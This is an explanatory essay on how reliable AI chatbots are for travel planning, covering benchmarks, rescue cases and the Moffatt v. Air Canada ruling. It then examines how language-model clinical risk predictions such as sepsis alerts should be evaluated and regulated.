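DeepSeek-V3.2 invented things about as rarely as GPT-5.6, but most of its plans would have sent people to places that were closed or that they could not reach in time. Checking only that each hotel and museum existed would not have caught this. Even GPT-5.6, which could search the database, included something that didn't exist or gave wrong details for something that did in about one plan in 20.

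GPT-5.6 failed most often on needs that the request implied but did not state. For example, if a request mentioned that the travellers were elderly or disabled, the program checked whether the places booked had facilities from a list for such people. GPT-5.6 fell short on 53.7% of the tasks with such needs. Qi and colleagues argue that every shortfall is the agent's fault, because each task has a human-checked plan that gets a perfect score. But those plans show only that an agent could satisfy the list, and the people who wrote the list may have misjudged what a particular traveller wants. The traveller with the bad knee would do better to ask for a hotel with a lift than to hope that the model infers the need.

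Models also often go over budget. In *TravelEval* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the best overall results but kept to the budget only 31% of the time. The rate was 38% for GPT-4o, and 63% and 92% for two comparison methods.

These tests check plans against a fixed database, but on a real trip rooms sell out, staff go on strike and landslides close paths. Qi and colleagues invented their prices and schedules so that they could score every plan exactly. A trip can also be possible but unpleasant, so *Trip+* (2026) has a language model simulate how tired or rained-on the traveller would be. It also tests agents over several rounds of conversation, and found that they often lost track of what the traveller had asked for earlier. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) uses requests from real users, including some that the agent should recognise as beyond its abilities.

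The two benchmarks with the clearest pass rules, TravelPlanner and TREK, don't cover visas, vaccinations or mountain routes. They also treat a repeated restaurant or a missing hotel facility as a failure, just like an impossible connection. A high score would therefore be encouraging for city breaks, but it would provide little evidence about the questions where a wrong answer does the most harm.

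### What travellers do with the answers

About 58% of American travellers now plan trips with AI, according to a report by the research firm Phocuswright, cited in Afar. Great Walks' *The perils of letting AI plan your next trip* (2025) gives a figure of around a third of international travellers, and Falson's *From wrong hours to dangerous hikes* (2026) gives more than one in ten Australians. The surveys covered different people and may have defined AI use differently, so the differences between these figures don't show a trend.

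These figures measure how many people use AI, not how many check its answers. Punkufer's *Zbog AI-a smo zapeli na vrhu planine*, a Croatian retelling of the BBC report, cites a 2024 survey in which 37% of people who had planned trips with AI complained of too little information, and about 33% said its recommendations had included false information. The second figure includes only people who noticed an error, so it leaves out anyone who ate happily at a restaurant without checking whether the chatbot had described it correctly.

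Noticing an error can change what people plan to do. In *When ChatGPT Gives Incorrect Answers*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) ran six experiments on how wrong information from ChatGPT affects people's willingness to follow its travel recommendations. They started from a theory that information influences a decision if it comes to mind easily and seems relevant. Participants considered error-free answers more accurate and trustworthy, and were more inclined to visit the places recommended. Errors made them less inclined to visit when the errors were prominent or in the same domain. The effect was weaker when several domains were involved or when participants were concentrating on their original task.

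An earlier paper by an overlapping team, *Effects of AI ChatGPT on travelers' travel decision-making* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023), also found that ChatGPT's mistakes affected travellers' intentions. Its four groups had 593, 337, 374 and 385 people.

Both papers measured people's intentions, and people who have already booked a holiday may behave differently. If the result about domains carries over to ordinary conversations, a traveller who catches a chatbot recommending a closed restaurant will become warier of its restaurant recommendations, but not necessarily of its visa advice, where caution would help her most. She uses the chatbot when she is busy planning, which may also be when she is least likely to look for errors.

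### Reported cases and how often they happen

Journalists have documented errors ranging from minor to serious. In Lisbon, ChatGPT sent a travel writer looking for the Palácio do Mago, a magicians' haunt that doesn't exist. Mark Pollard, an Australian author, relied on ChatGPT's answer that he didn't need a visa for Chile. He could not board his flight in Mexico City and missed the conference where he was due to appear. Both cases come from a list by the betting company Bodog in Boston 25 News' *Bad travel advice from AI*, which is not a strong source, although it names the people involved.

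At the end of August 2026, three inexperienced hikers needed rescuing from Mount Shasta in California after planning their climb with Google's Gemini. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026), they reached the summit at about seven in the evening, though rangers recommend turning back at noon. One of them hurt his knee on the way down, and they spent the night in a canyon. The sheriff's office blamed Gemini for recommending far too little food and water. Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger, thought the information "wasn't terrible" and that the men had also made bad decisions. Both may be right, because food for an eight-hour climb is not enough for one that lasts into the next day.

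Two Lithuanian hikers in Poland's Tatra mountains asked ChatGPT for a faster way to a valley and ended up on a traverse that required climbing experience they didn't have. A helicopter had to pick them up (Digital Trends, *ChatGPT's hiking advice left two hikers stranded on a mountain in Poland*).

A chatbot's mistake can mislead people who never used the chatbot. A tour company in Tasmania published an article recommending the hot springs at Weldborough, a former mining village that has never had any. The owner told reporters that he had outsourced his marketing to a firm that used AI, and that some posts had gone online unchecked while he was abroad. According to the Greek news report *Πώς τα ΑΙ ταξιδιωτικά site στέλνουν τους τουρίστες* (in.gr, 2026), one group of 24 made a detour to find the springs. Such articles weaken the usual advice to check a chatbot's answer on another website,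 since that website may contain AI-written text too.

These stories show that such errors happen but not how often, because correct answers rarely make the news. Repeated coverage can also make one event look like several. Two tourists in Peru paid about $160 to reach the start of a hike to a "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which ChatGPT or a similar tool had apparently invented. The AI Incident Database lists four reports of this case, and newspapers in several countries have retold it, with some details changing. Boston 25 News describes a local guide warning the tourists just as they set off, while an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI-Generated Travel Advice Sends Tourists to Non-Existent and Dangerous Destinations in Peru* (2025) describes tourists stranded in remote areas.

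It is also hard to tell how much the AI contributed. After a helicopter crew in British Columbia rescued a 16-year-old from a ledge, news stories focused on his use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. He later said he had also used Google Maps and a popular hiking app, according to Mother Jones' *Using AI to Plan Backcountry Trips Is Getting People Into Big Trouble* (2026).

A better test of whether AI advice endangers hikers would compare the share of rescued hikers who used AI with the share of similar hikers who did. At Grand Teton National Park in Wyoming, the share of visitors who reported using AI for travel information rose from zero to 26% in about a year. If AI had no effect on safety and rescued hikers were like other visitors, about a quarter of them would still have used it, so finding some AI users among them doesn't show that AI caused harm. On Mount Shasta, one rescue had involved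 AI by early September, in a year on track for the usual dozen rescues. That is about 8%, which is lower than 26%, but hikers on a high volcano differ from ordinary park visitors, and rescuers may not always ask about AI use.

The total number of rescues doesn't help much either. Mount Shasta averages 12 a year, and totals of 8 or 16 are unremarkable, so AI could cause two or three extra rescues there without anyone noticing it in the figures. Mother Jones also reports 312 search-and-rescue calls in Wyoming in 2026, compared with 466 in 2025, but the 2026 figure covers only part of the year. The records don't show an increase in accidents due to AI, but they are too coarse to rule out a small one.

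### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The clearest ruling so far on who is responsible for a chatbot's answer concerned wrong advice about a fare, which does less harm than wrong advice about a mountain. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which settles small claims, issued the ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked the chatbot there about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that anyone who needed to travel immediately, or had "already travelled", could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

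Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto and later one back, for $1,630.36 in total (all sums are in Canadian dollars). An employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt applied for the reduction on 17 November, well within the 90 days, and spent months exchanging emails with the airline, which did not pay. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link to the correct page.

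Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on that site. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff but never submitted the relevant part.

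Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been negligent in making it, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers found for Moffatt on every point. Air Canada had not explained why its policy page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

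Lawyers disagree about how much the case matters. Sookman (2024), in *moffatt v air canada a misrepresentation by an ai chatbot*, calls it a milestone, though an incremental step from earlier law on automated tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, considers it a low-level decision with superficial analysis. The ruling doesn't establish that the chatbot ran on a language model. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

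For people deciding whether to put a chatbot on a company's website, liability matters much more than the technology. If the company must pay when a customer reasonably relies on a wrong answer, it has a reason to check the chatbot more carefully. The company can be responsible even when a traveller could have checked the answer with one click.

Rivers's reasoning doesn't extend easily to a general-purpose chatbot, because it relied on the commercial relationship between an airline and its customer and on the airline's responsibility for its own site. If the same false refund policy had come from ChatGPT, Air Canada would not have made the statement, and Moffatt would have needed a different argument against a different company. Travellers therefore have some reason to get fare information from the airline itself and to keep a screenshot, as Moffatt did.

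### When the system books the trip

When a chatbot only gives advice, the traveller can check the plan before she pays, but if it can also book, an error may cost her money before she sees it. In the reliability tests, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations by agents handling airline customer service.

Booking catches one kind of error, because an agent cannot reserve a room in a hotel that doesn't exist. But the agent can still book a real hotel on the wrong date or in the wrong town, and those mistakes become more expensive once someone has paid. A trip can also fail even when every booking succeeds. For example, one website may sell the agent a flight that lands at 14:00 and another a train that leaves at 14:10, and neither checks whether the traveller can make the connection. In TREK, even the best model's plans had some kind of timetable problem about one time in seven.

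The traveller should therefore see the whole trip, with dates, total price and cancellation deadlines, before the agent pays for anything. The agent should get her approval for each purchase that she cannot cancel. She could let it book a refundable room without asking if she sets a spending limit and checks the booking before the cancellation deadline. If the agent assembles a journey from two cheaper tickets and she misses the connection, she may have to pay for a new flight herself, whereas the airline would normally rebook her if both flights were on one ticket.

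### A standard for each question

For restaurants and other matters of taste, a traveller needs a chatbot that is right more often than not and leaves out places that have closed. Saving an hour of reading reviews is worth an occasional bad dinner.

For opening hours, a direct link to the museum's own page matters more than a small gain in accuracy, because it makes checking easy enough for a traveler to do for nearly every museum. She should always confirm the time of the day's last ropeway, ferry or train with the operator before she sets out.

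A traveler needs to confirm connections with the airline and entry rules with the government. If a wrong visa answer would cost her €1,500 and checking it costs €5, she could rely on the chatbot alone only if it were wrong less than once in 300 times. Showing that would take about 900 independent trials without an error, and a government can change its rules the next day. The chatbot can still help her find the official page and understand it, if it asks for her nationality first.

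A traveler should not rely on a chatbot alone for vaccinations or a mountain route, however well it scores on a general accuracy test. A good chatbot would tell her plainly that she needs a travel clinic or a ranger station, early enough for her to act on it. It could also help her prepare, for example by listing the countries and dates that the clinic will ask about. Developers can test for this by counting how often the chatbot refers people to someone qualified when a mistake could injure them, including when the question looks as harmless as asking about a closing time.

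## Clinical prediction: what a risk estimate must show

A doctor has reason to act on a model's estimate of a patient's sepsis risk only if the model has done well on earlier patients and this patient resembles them. A traveller can check a chatbot's visa answer with the government, but nobody can tell the doctor the patient's true risk, and one patient's outcome won't show whether the estimate was right.

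### From the record to the outcome

Suppose that one evening a model processes the record of a man recovering from bowel surgery, including his age, temperature, heart rate, blood results and nurses' notes. The model estimates a 7% chance that he will develop sepsis within 24 hours. This exceeds the hospital's 5% threshold, so the system alerts a doctor, who examines him, orders blood tests and perhaps starts antibiotics. By the next evening he has either developed sepsis or stayed well.

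The patient benefits only if every step works. Even a good model may give a bad estimate if nobody has entered his latest temperature. If the threshold is too high, a good estimate won't trigger an alert. An alert doesn't help him if the doctor ignores it or has already started antibiotics. Most published studies test only the estimate.

Conventional prediction models usually use numbers and codes, but much of what nurses and doctors know about a patient is in their written notes. One use of a language model is to read and summarise these notes. In *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, Liu, Brown and colleagues (2026) had models summarise how ill emergency patients were at two American medical centres. They then gave each summary back to the model with the patient's coded record and asked whether the patient would return within nine days and need admission.

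The language model can also produce the probability itself. In *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write a prediction and how likely it was. Liu and colleagues instead compared the probabilities a language model gave to "yes" and "no" as the next word.

Another approach uses the language model to prepare data for a different model. The language model turns each record into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that records with similar meanings get similar lists. A simple statistical method, such as logistic regression, then learns from past patients which embeddings go with which outcomes. *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (2025) reports that this combination predicted outcomes better than a model built for health records and a model based on counts of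 recorded events.

In *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026) rewrote coded events as ordinary phrases, trained the open model Mistral-7B on the histories of about 290,000 patients, and added a final layer that outputs a probability. The system writes no text, so it can't hallucinate a diagnosis, but its probability can still be wrong.

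Liu and colleagues found that about 24% of the patient summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Flash contained at least one clinical fact that the record did not support, most often a condition. Their automatic check, run at one centre, would not detect a summary that stated every fact correctly but misjudged how ill the patient was. A doctor who saw only the final probability would not know if it rested partly on a condition her patient doesn't have.

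### When 98% accuracy is worthless

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis. A program that predicts "no sepsis" for everyone is 98% accurate but misses all 20 cases. Now suppose a model has 80% sensitivity (it raises an alarm for 80% of the patients who will develop sepsis) and 90% specificity (it raises no alarm for 90% of those who won't). It finds 16 of the 20 cases and raises 98 false alarms. Its accuracy is only 89.8%, and its positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that are correct, is only 14% (16 of 114).

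| Policy | Cases found | False alarms | Accuracy | Net benefit at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examine nobody | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | 0 |
| Examine patients with an alarm | 16 | 98 | 89.8% | 0.011 |
| Examine everybody | 20 | 980 | 2.0% | −0.032 |

Researchers usually report a model's discrimination, which is how well its scores separate patients who will have the event from those who won't. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who will have the event gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who won't, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

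There are 20 × 980, or 19,600, such pairs in the example. The model raises an alarm for only the right patient in 16 × 882, or 14,112, of them. It treats both patients alike in another 5,096 pairs, each of which counts as half, adding 2,548. The AUROC is therefore (14,112 + 2,548)/19,600, or 0.85.

The AUROC would stay the same if sepsis were ten times as common. With 200 cases among 1,000 patients, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 160 correct alarms and 80 false ones, so 67% of the alarms would be right instead of 14%. The AUROC also does not measure calibration. If a fault halved every estimate, the order of the patients and the AUROC would not change, but a man with an 8% risk would get an estimate of 4% and fall below the hospital's threshold. *Transforming sepsis management* therefore argues that hospitals also need the sensitivity and positive predictive value at the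 threshold they will use.

Net benefit combines these results with the costs of errors. For N patients and a threshold probability t,

net benefit = correct alarms/N − (false alarms/N) × t/(1 − t).

A 5% threshold implies that missing a case is 19 times as bad as raising a false alarm, so 19 false alarms cancel out one case found. The model's 98 false alarms cancel out about 5.2 of its 16 cases. That leaves 10.8 per 1,000 patients, or 0.011 per patient. The model is as useful as one that found about 11 of the 20 cases with no false alarms.

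The model is useful if the hospital's threshold for examining a patient is a sepsis risk between 0.45% and 14%. Four of the 886 patients without an alarm have sepsis, a risk of 0.45%, so a hospital with a lower threshold should examine everybody. A hospital with a threshold above 14% should not examine anyone on the basis of this alarm.

### Language models against locally trained models

*ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 large language models with five smaller ones and 11 conventional models. The table shows some of its results alongside those of other studies from 2025 and 2026.

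| Study | Outcome and data | Language model | AUROC | Comparison model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Discharge within 24 hours, coded record | GPT-4 with five example patients | 0.638 | Gradient-boosted trees | 0.847 |
| Brown and colleagues | Move to intensive care within 24 hours, coded record | GPT-4 with five example patients | 0.610 | Gradient-boosted trees | 0.894 |
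| Zhu and colleagues | Death in hospital, notes from the first 24 hours | DeepSeek-R1, no examples | 0.908 | GatorTron, a smaller language model trained for the task | 0.880 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Death in hospital, coded record of the whole stay | GPT-4o with examples | 0.860 | AdaCare, trained on all the data | 0.943 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Death in intensive care, coded record | Mistral-7B, no training for the task | 0.559 | Transformer trained on medical codes | 0.866 |
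| Gupta and colleagues | Death in intensive care, coded record | Mistral-7B, trained for the task | 0.887 | Transformer trained on medical codes | 0.866 |
| Liu and colleagues | Return and admission, Weill Cornell | Gemini 2.5 Flash with examples | 0.746 | CatBoost (gradient-boosted trees) | 0.723 |
| Liu and colleagues | Return and admission, Vanderbilt | GPT-5 mini, no examples | 0.789 | Logistic regression | 0.799 |

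Language models do worst when asked to make predictions from a coded record without being trained for the task. *REACT-LLM* (2025) found a similar result when it tested six language models with five ways of writing the prompt. None beat conventional models on any of seven outcomes. This is to be expected, since the conventional models had learned from thousands of patients at the same hospital. Brown and colleagues also chose some of the inputs for their discharge task based on which were most useful to the tree models. Every language model in the table is more than a year old, so newer ones may do better.

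The language models are much stronger on written notes. Zhu and colleagues write that leading models "decisively outperform" smaller trained ones there, but the evidence is weaker than that phrase suggests. Their test on notes from the first day had 200 patients, of whom 20 died. With so few deaths, an AUROC near 0.9 is uncertain by roughly 0.09 in either direction, so a lead of 0.03 could easily be due to chance.

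They also report an AUROC of 0.979 for identifying deaths from discharge summaries, but doctors write those summaries after the outcome. The researchers deleted words such as "deceased", though other passages can still reveal the death, and they say that this tests document classification rather than prediction. Performance in predicting deaths on the ward would be much worse.

More data did not always help. GPT-5's AUROC for predicting readmission was 0.863 from the discharge summary alone, but fell to 0.738 when Zhu and colleagues added the coded record to the prompt.

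Training made the largest difference in the study by Gupta and colleagues, where it took Mistral-7B from little better than chance to first place. The model's understanding of medical language seems to have contributed, because the AUROC for death in intensive care fell from 0.887 to 0.772 when they replaced the descriptions of events with bare codes and repeated the training. However, the trained model's margin over the best conventional model was only about 0.02. It was also slower, taking 301 milliseconds per patient against 9 for the transformer, though this difference hardly matters on a ward.

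Its results for death anywhere in the hospital show that an excellent AUROC can come with many false alarms. Only 2.8% of admissions ended in death. The AUROC was 0.932, but the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.333. This second measure is roughly the average share of alarms that are right as the hospital lowers the cut-off to catch more cases. A third is far better than the 2.8% that random alarms would achieve, but it still means that, on average, about two in three alarms are false.

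Liu and colleagues found that the better choice between a language model and logistic regression depended on the hospital. At Weill Cornell in New York, the language model performed slightly better. At Vanderbilt in Tennessee, logistic regression did at least as well at a tiny fraction of the cost. Liu and colleagues suggest that Vanderbilt's coded records already contain most of the useful information, leaving less for a language model to find in the notes. This is plausible but unproven, because the hospitals also used different language models and Vanderbilt's sample had only 106 returning patients.

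Even at Weill Cornell, the advantage is hard to turn into a recommendation. On a shared test set with 231 returning patients, CatBoost identified 172 and Gemini 164, despite Gemini's higher AUROC. CatBoost may also have raised more false alarms, so this count doesn't settle the matter either. The best Gemini set-up used about 17,600 tokens per patient. (The paper also gives a figure of about 56,300, but that adds four separate experiments together.)

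Language models have a clearer advantage when there are few patients to learn from. In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, Bigan and Dufour (2026) put records of 10, 20 or 50 past patients into the prompt and asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 about new ones. With fewer than 50 past patients, the language models did better on average than conventional methods. With ten, their AUROCs already ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 across three diseases. For a rare disease, this could make a rough estimate possible where there would otherwise be none. The researchers work for TinyPred and so may have an interest in small datasets, but they sensibly used data published after the models' training had ended.

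Calibration gets much less attention than discrimination. Brown and colleagues found that the trees' probabilities matched outcomes almost perfectly, while those of both GPT models were far off. For readmission, Gupta and colleagues reported calibration slopes of 1.01 and 1.03, close to the ideal of 1. A lower slope means the estimates are too extreme. For deaths, some other models were better calibrated than theirs on some measures. Liu and colleagues didn't test calibration, so their results can help a hospital rank patients but not decide who has a risk above 5%.

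The Brier score can be misleading when the outcome is rare, because it rewards low estimates. GPT-3.5 scored 0.06 on the intensive-care task, apparently much better than GPT-4's 0.219, but its AUROC of 0.517 shows that it could barely distinguish patients who had the outcome from those who did not. It had probably given nearly everyone a low risk. In the sepsis example, a program that gave all 1,000 patients a risk of zero would get an excellent Brier score of 0.02.

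Most of this evidence also comes from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *REACT-LLM*, Zhu and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues, and one of the two tasks in Brown and colleagues all use MIMIC, a collection of the hospital's records. Agreement between these studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between studies from different hospitals would be.

### How the Epic sepsis model failed elsewhere

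A conventional model shows what can happen when a predictor moves to a new hospital. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the sepsis model that Epic Systems offered with its hospital record-keeping software. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes version 1 of the model as a regression model with fixed coefficients, so each hospital got the same formula.

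In its own documents, Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. Wong, Otles and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.63 in their 2021 paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. External validation means testing a model on patients from places or periods other than those it was built on. They used 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

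At the alert level studied, the Epic sepsis model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Its sensitivity was 33% and its positive predictive value was 12%. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) cites these two percentages alongside its own test in two emergency departments. The model could have helped most with sepsis patients whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time, but it flagged only 183 of them.

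Among patients without an alert, 5.4% had sepsis, compared with 12.1% of those with one. On these figures, the model could have helped only hospitals whose threshold for examining a patient fell in the narrow range between those rates. A hospital with a threshold of 5% would have done better to examine every patient, and one with a threshold of 15% to ignore the alerts.

Other hospitals got different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs for version 1 ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Even if the best result was accurate for the hospital where the model was tested, it may not apply to a buyer's own hospital.

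In version 2, released in November 2022, Epic replaced the fixed formula with decision trees trained on each hospital's data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and reports AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The patients and methods differ from Michigan's, so local training may not explain all of the gain. Positive predictive value was still low and there were still many alerts, as we would expect with an uncommon illness.

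Counting alerts per prediction can hide part of this burden, because sepsis models recalculate a patient's risk throughout the stay. Suppose a model makes one prediction an hour, and each has a 1% chance of being a false alarm. If the errors were independent, a patient who stayed well for three days would have a 52% chance of setting off at least one (1 − 0.99⁷²). Real errors tend to cluster in the same patients, so the true figure would be lower. A hospital still needs results per patient as well as per prediction.

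A language model could fail in a new hospital for the same reasons. Doctors there may use different abbreviations, order tests at different points or record sepsis by different criteria. The hospital can retrain an open model on its own patients. It usually has fewer options with a closed chatbot, but it can still correct the final numbers. If patients who get an estimate of 10% fall ill only 5% of the time, the software can display 5%. This fixes calibration but doesn't change how patients are ranked by risk, so the AUROC stays the same.

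### Good averages and bad results for some patients

A model can be well calibrated overall and still be wrong about a group of patients. Suppose it gives 1,000 patients a 10% risk of sepsis, and 100 of them develop it. Those 100 include 64 of the 800 patients who speak the hospital's main language (8%) and 36 of the 200 who don't (18%). The model may underestimate the risk for the 200 because nurses without an interpreter wrote shorter notes about them. If the alarm threshold is 12%, none of the 1,000 patients will trigger an alarm, though the 200 should.

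*CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested how language affects medical answers. It used 28,800 items in 15 languages to evaluate 13 models on truthfulness, fairness, safety, robustness and privacy. GPT-4o generated the items from professionally translated health information, and doctors and native speakers checked samples. The researchers grouped the languages into three tiers by how much material exists for training models. The high tier includes English, Arabic and Hindi, the middle tier includes Russian and Bengali, and the low tier includes Swahili and Nepali.

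In one task, models were told to decline if they were unsure, and were scored on how often they did so instead of giving a wrong answer. Phi-4-mini, a small model, declined 91% of the time in the middle tier but only 25% in the low tier. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 91% to 84% between the same tiers. Three models with extra medical training declined only 40% to 42% of the time in the middle tier, so a model labelled "medical" is not necessarily cautious.

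Ghosh and colleagues conclude that performance generally falls from the high tier to the low one, but some of their results don't fit this pattern. When they asked about drugs approved after the models' training, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly declined to answer 91% of the time in the high tier, 97% in the middle and 96% in the low. A tier's average can also hide a bad result in one language, so a hospital with many Somali patients needs the result for Somali.

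CLINIC tests answers to health questions rather than estimates of risk, so although it gives a hospital a reason to check calibration in each language, it doesn't show how much calibration will differ between them. Other research on trustworthy language models in medicine also tends to focus on answers rather than risk estimates. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Trustworthiness of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (Aljohani, Hou and colleagues, 2025) sorts 69 papers under headings such as truthfulness, privacy and fairness, but has none for calibration.

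Brown and colleagues found GPT-4 the fairest model across race, sex and age by their measures, but it was also poor at predicting. A model that raised alarms by tossing a coin would have the same error rates in every group and would help none of them. Zhu and colleagues report that the leading language models were generally fairer than conventional ones and were not obviously poor at predicting. They also found that training for a task sometimes widened the differences between groups, so the hospital can't assume that a gain in average accuracy will benefit every group.

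### What to require before use

The hospital should first test the model on its own past patients, using only what staff knew when they would have needed the estimate. As a rough rule, statisticians want at least 100 patients who had the event and 100 who didn't. If 2% of patients develop sepsis, the hospital would need 5,000 patients to get 100 cases. To get 100 cases in a group that makes up a tenth of the patients, it would need 50,000.

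Information can leak into such a test less obviously than through a discharge summary. If one patient's admissions are in both the training data and the test data, the model may do well because it was trained on that patient's records. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) kept both patients and admissions separate between the two sets. It also compared its model with a program that gives everyone the average risk. Any model should beat that program, and the comparison takes almost no work.

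To judge a published study, the hospital needs to know what the researchers did. TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting guideline published in 2025, has 19 main items for medical studies of language models, covering details such as the exact model version, the prompts, the data and how researchers scored the output. A complete report can still describe a bad study, so readers can use PROBAST+AI, also from 2025, to judge the quality of a prediction study's participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis.

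Asking these questions would reveal several of the problems above, including discharge summaries written after the outcome and a test with 20 deaths. It would also reveal conclusions that go beyond the data. For example, Zhu and colleagues write that language models miss cases because of flawed clinical reasoning, but their error analysis included only one missed case.

Such weaknesses are common in medical prediction. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection* reviews models for patients with a tear in the body's main artery. The machine-learning models had an average AUROC of 0.891 for predicting early death, while older risk scores typically get between 0.70 and 0.82. According to the review, many of the studies had a high risk of bias, which may account for some of the difference. Only 72.5% of the studies checked calibration, and they used different methods.

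A model that performs well on old records should next run silently, producing estimates for current patients that the staff treating them don't see. This shows whether data arrive in time and how many alerts staff would get. It also tests the estimates more cleanly, because doctors who respond to alerts change the outcomes. Suppose 100 patients each have a 30% risk of falling ill without early treatment, and alerts lead to treatment that prevents half the cases. Only about 15 will fall ill, so a model that correctly estimated the risk will appear to have overestimated it by a factor of two. If the hospital then retrained the model on these patients, its estimates for similar patients would be too low, because their risk without early treatment would still be 30%.

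Only a prospective trial can show whether the alerts help patients. The hospital could introduce the model on randomly chosen wards and compare them with the others. The trial would have to be large to detect a difference in deaths. If 2% of patients develop sepsis, a fifth of those die, and the model prevents a fifth of the deaths, mortality falls from 4 to 3.2 per 1,000. Detecting that reliably would take nearly 90,000 patients in each group, and more if the trial assigns whole wards. A smaller trial could measure how soon patients with sepsis get antibiotics, as long as it also counts patients who get them unnecessarily.

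After that, the hospital has to keep checking. If it sees 1,000 patients a month and expects 20 cases, 35 cases in a month would be a clear warning. A rise of 20% is much harder to notice, since 24 cases instead of 20 is well within ordinary variation. The difference would stand out only after about five months, with 120 cases against an expected 100. Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025), in *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, point out that people who use a model through a chat window often can't tell which version they have. If the hospital uses a model this way, its five months of results might come from three different models.

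### The same question under different law

A doctor could estimate a patient's risk of sepsis with software sold for that purpose, or she could paste the patient's record into a general chatbot and ask. Both might give an estimate of 12%. The law may treat the two tools very differently, because the duties it imposes depend largely on the use the maker intends.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or prediction. The manufacturer's instructions, labels and advertising help establish that purpose. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa, or in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An independent body must assess software in these classes before it is sold. Some devices certified under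 older rules can stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028 if they meet certain conditions.

The EU's AI Act classes AI in devices that need such an assessment as high-risk and adds duties for its developers. They must manage risks, document their data, allow for human oversight and monitor the system after sale. The Act also requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but sets no number, so somebody still has to decide how many missed cases are acceptable.

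Most of these duties are not yet in force. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, including emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some software that supports health professionals' decisions. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations so that they need not rely mainly on the software. Revised FDA guidance from January 2026 is more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically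 appropriate. A sepsis alarm would still usually count as a device because a doctor in an emergency has too little time to review its basis. A language model's written reasons may also fail to meet the review requirement if they leave out what produced the estimate.

A general chatbot can fall outside these rules because its maker offers it for writing, coding, travel and much else. OpenAI says that even ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Such a statement doesn't settle the question if the company's advertising suggests otherwise. But if regulators accept it, nobody has to show how well the chatbot estimates sepsis risk before a doctor asks it to. The AI Act has separate requirements for companies that make general-purpose models, including technical documentation, but they don't include testing the model for that use.

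If the hospital builds the chatbot into its own alert system, it may take on the provider's duties under the AI Act, which can apply to an organisation that gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose. The hospital may also become the manufacturer of a medical device, though the EU has special rules for devices that hospitals make and use themselves. A doctor who asks the chatbot one question probably doesn't trigger these rules, but she still has her professional duties and must protect the patient's data.

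Legal status is therefore weak evidence of quality. The unregulated chatbot might give better estimates than the regulated product, but the hospital would have no comparable evidence that it did.

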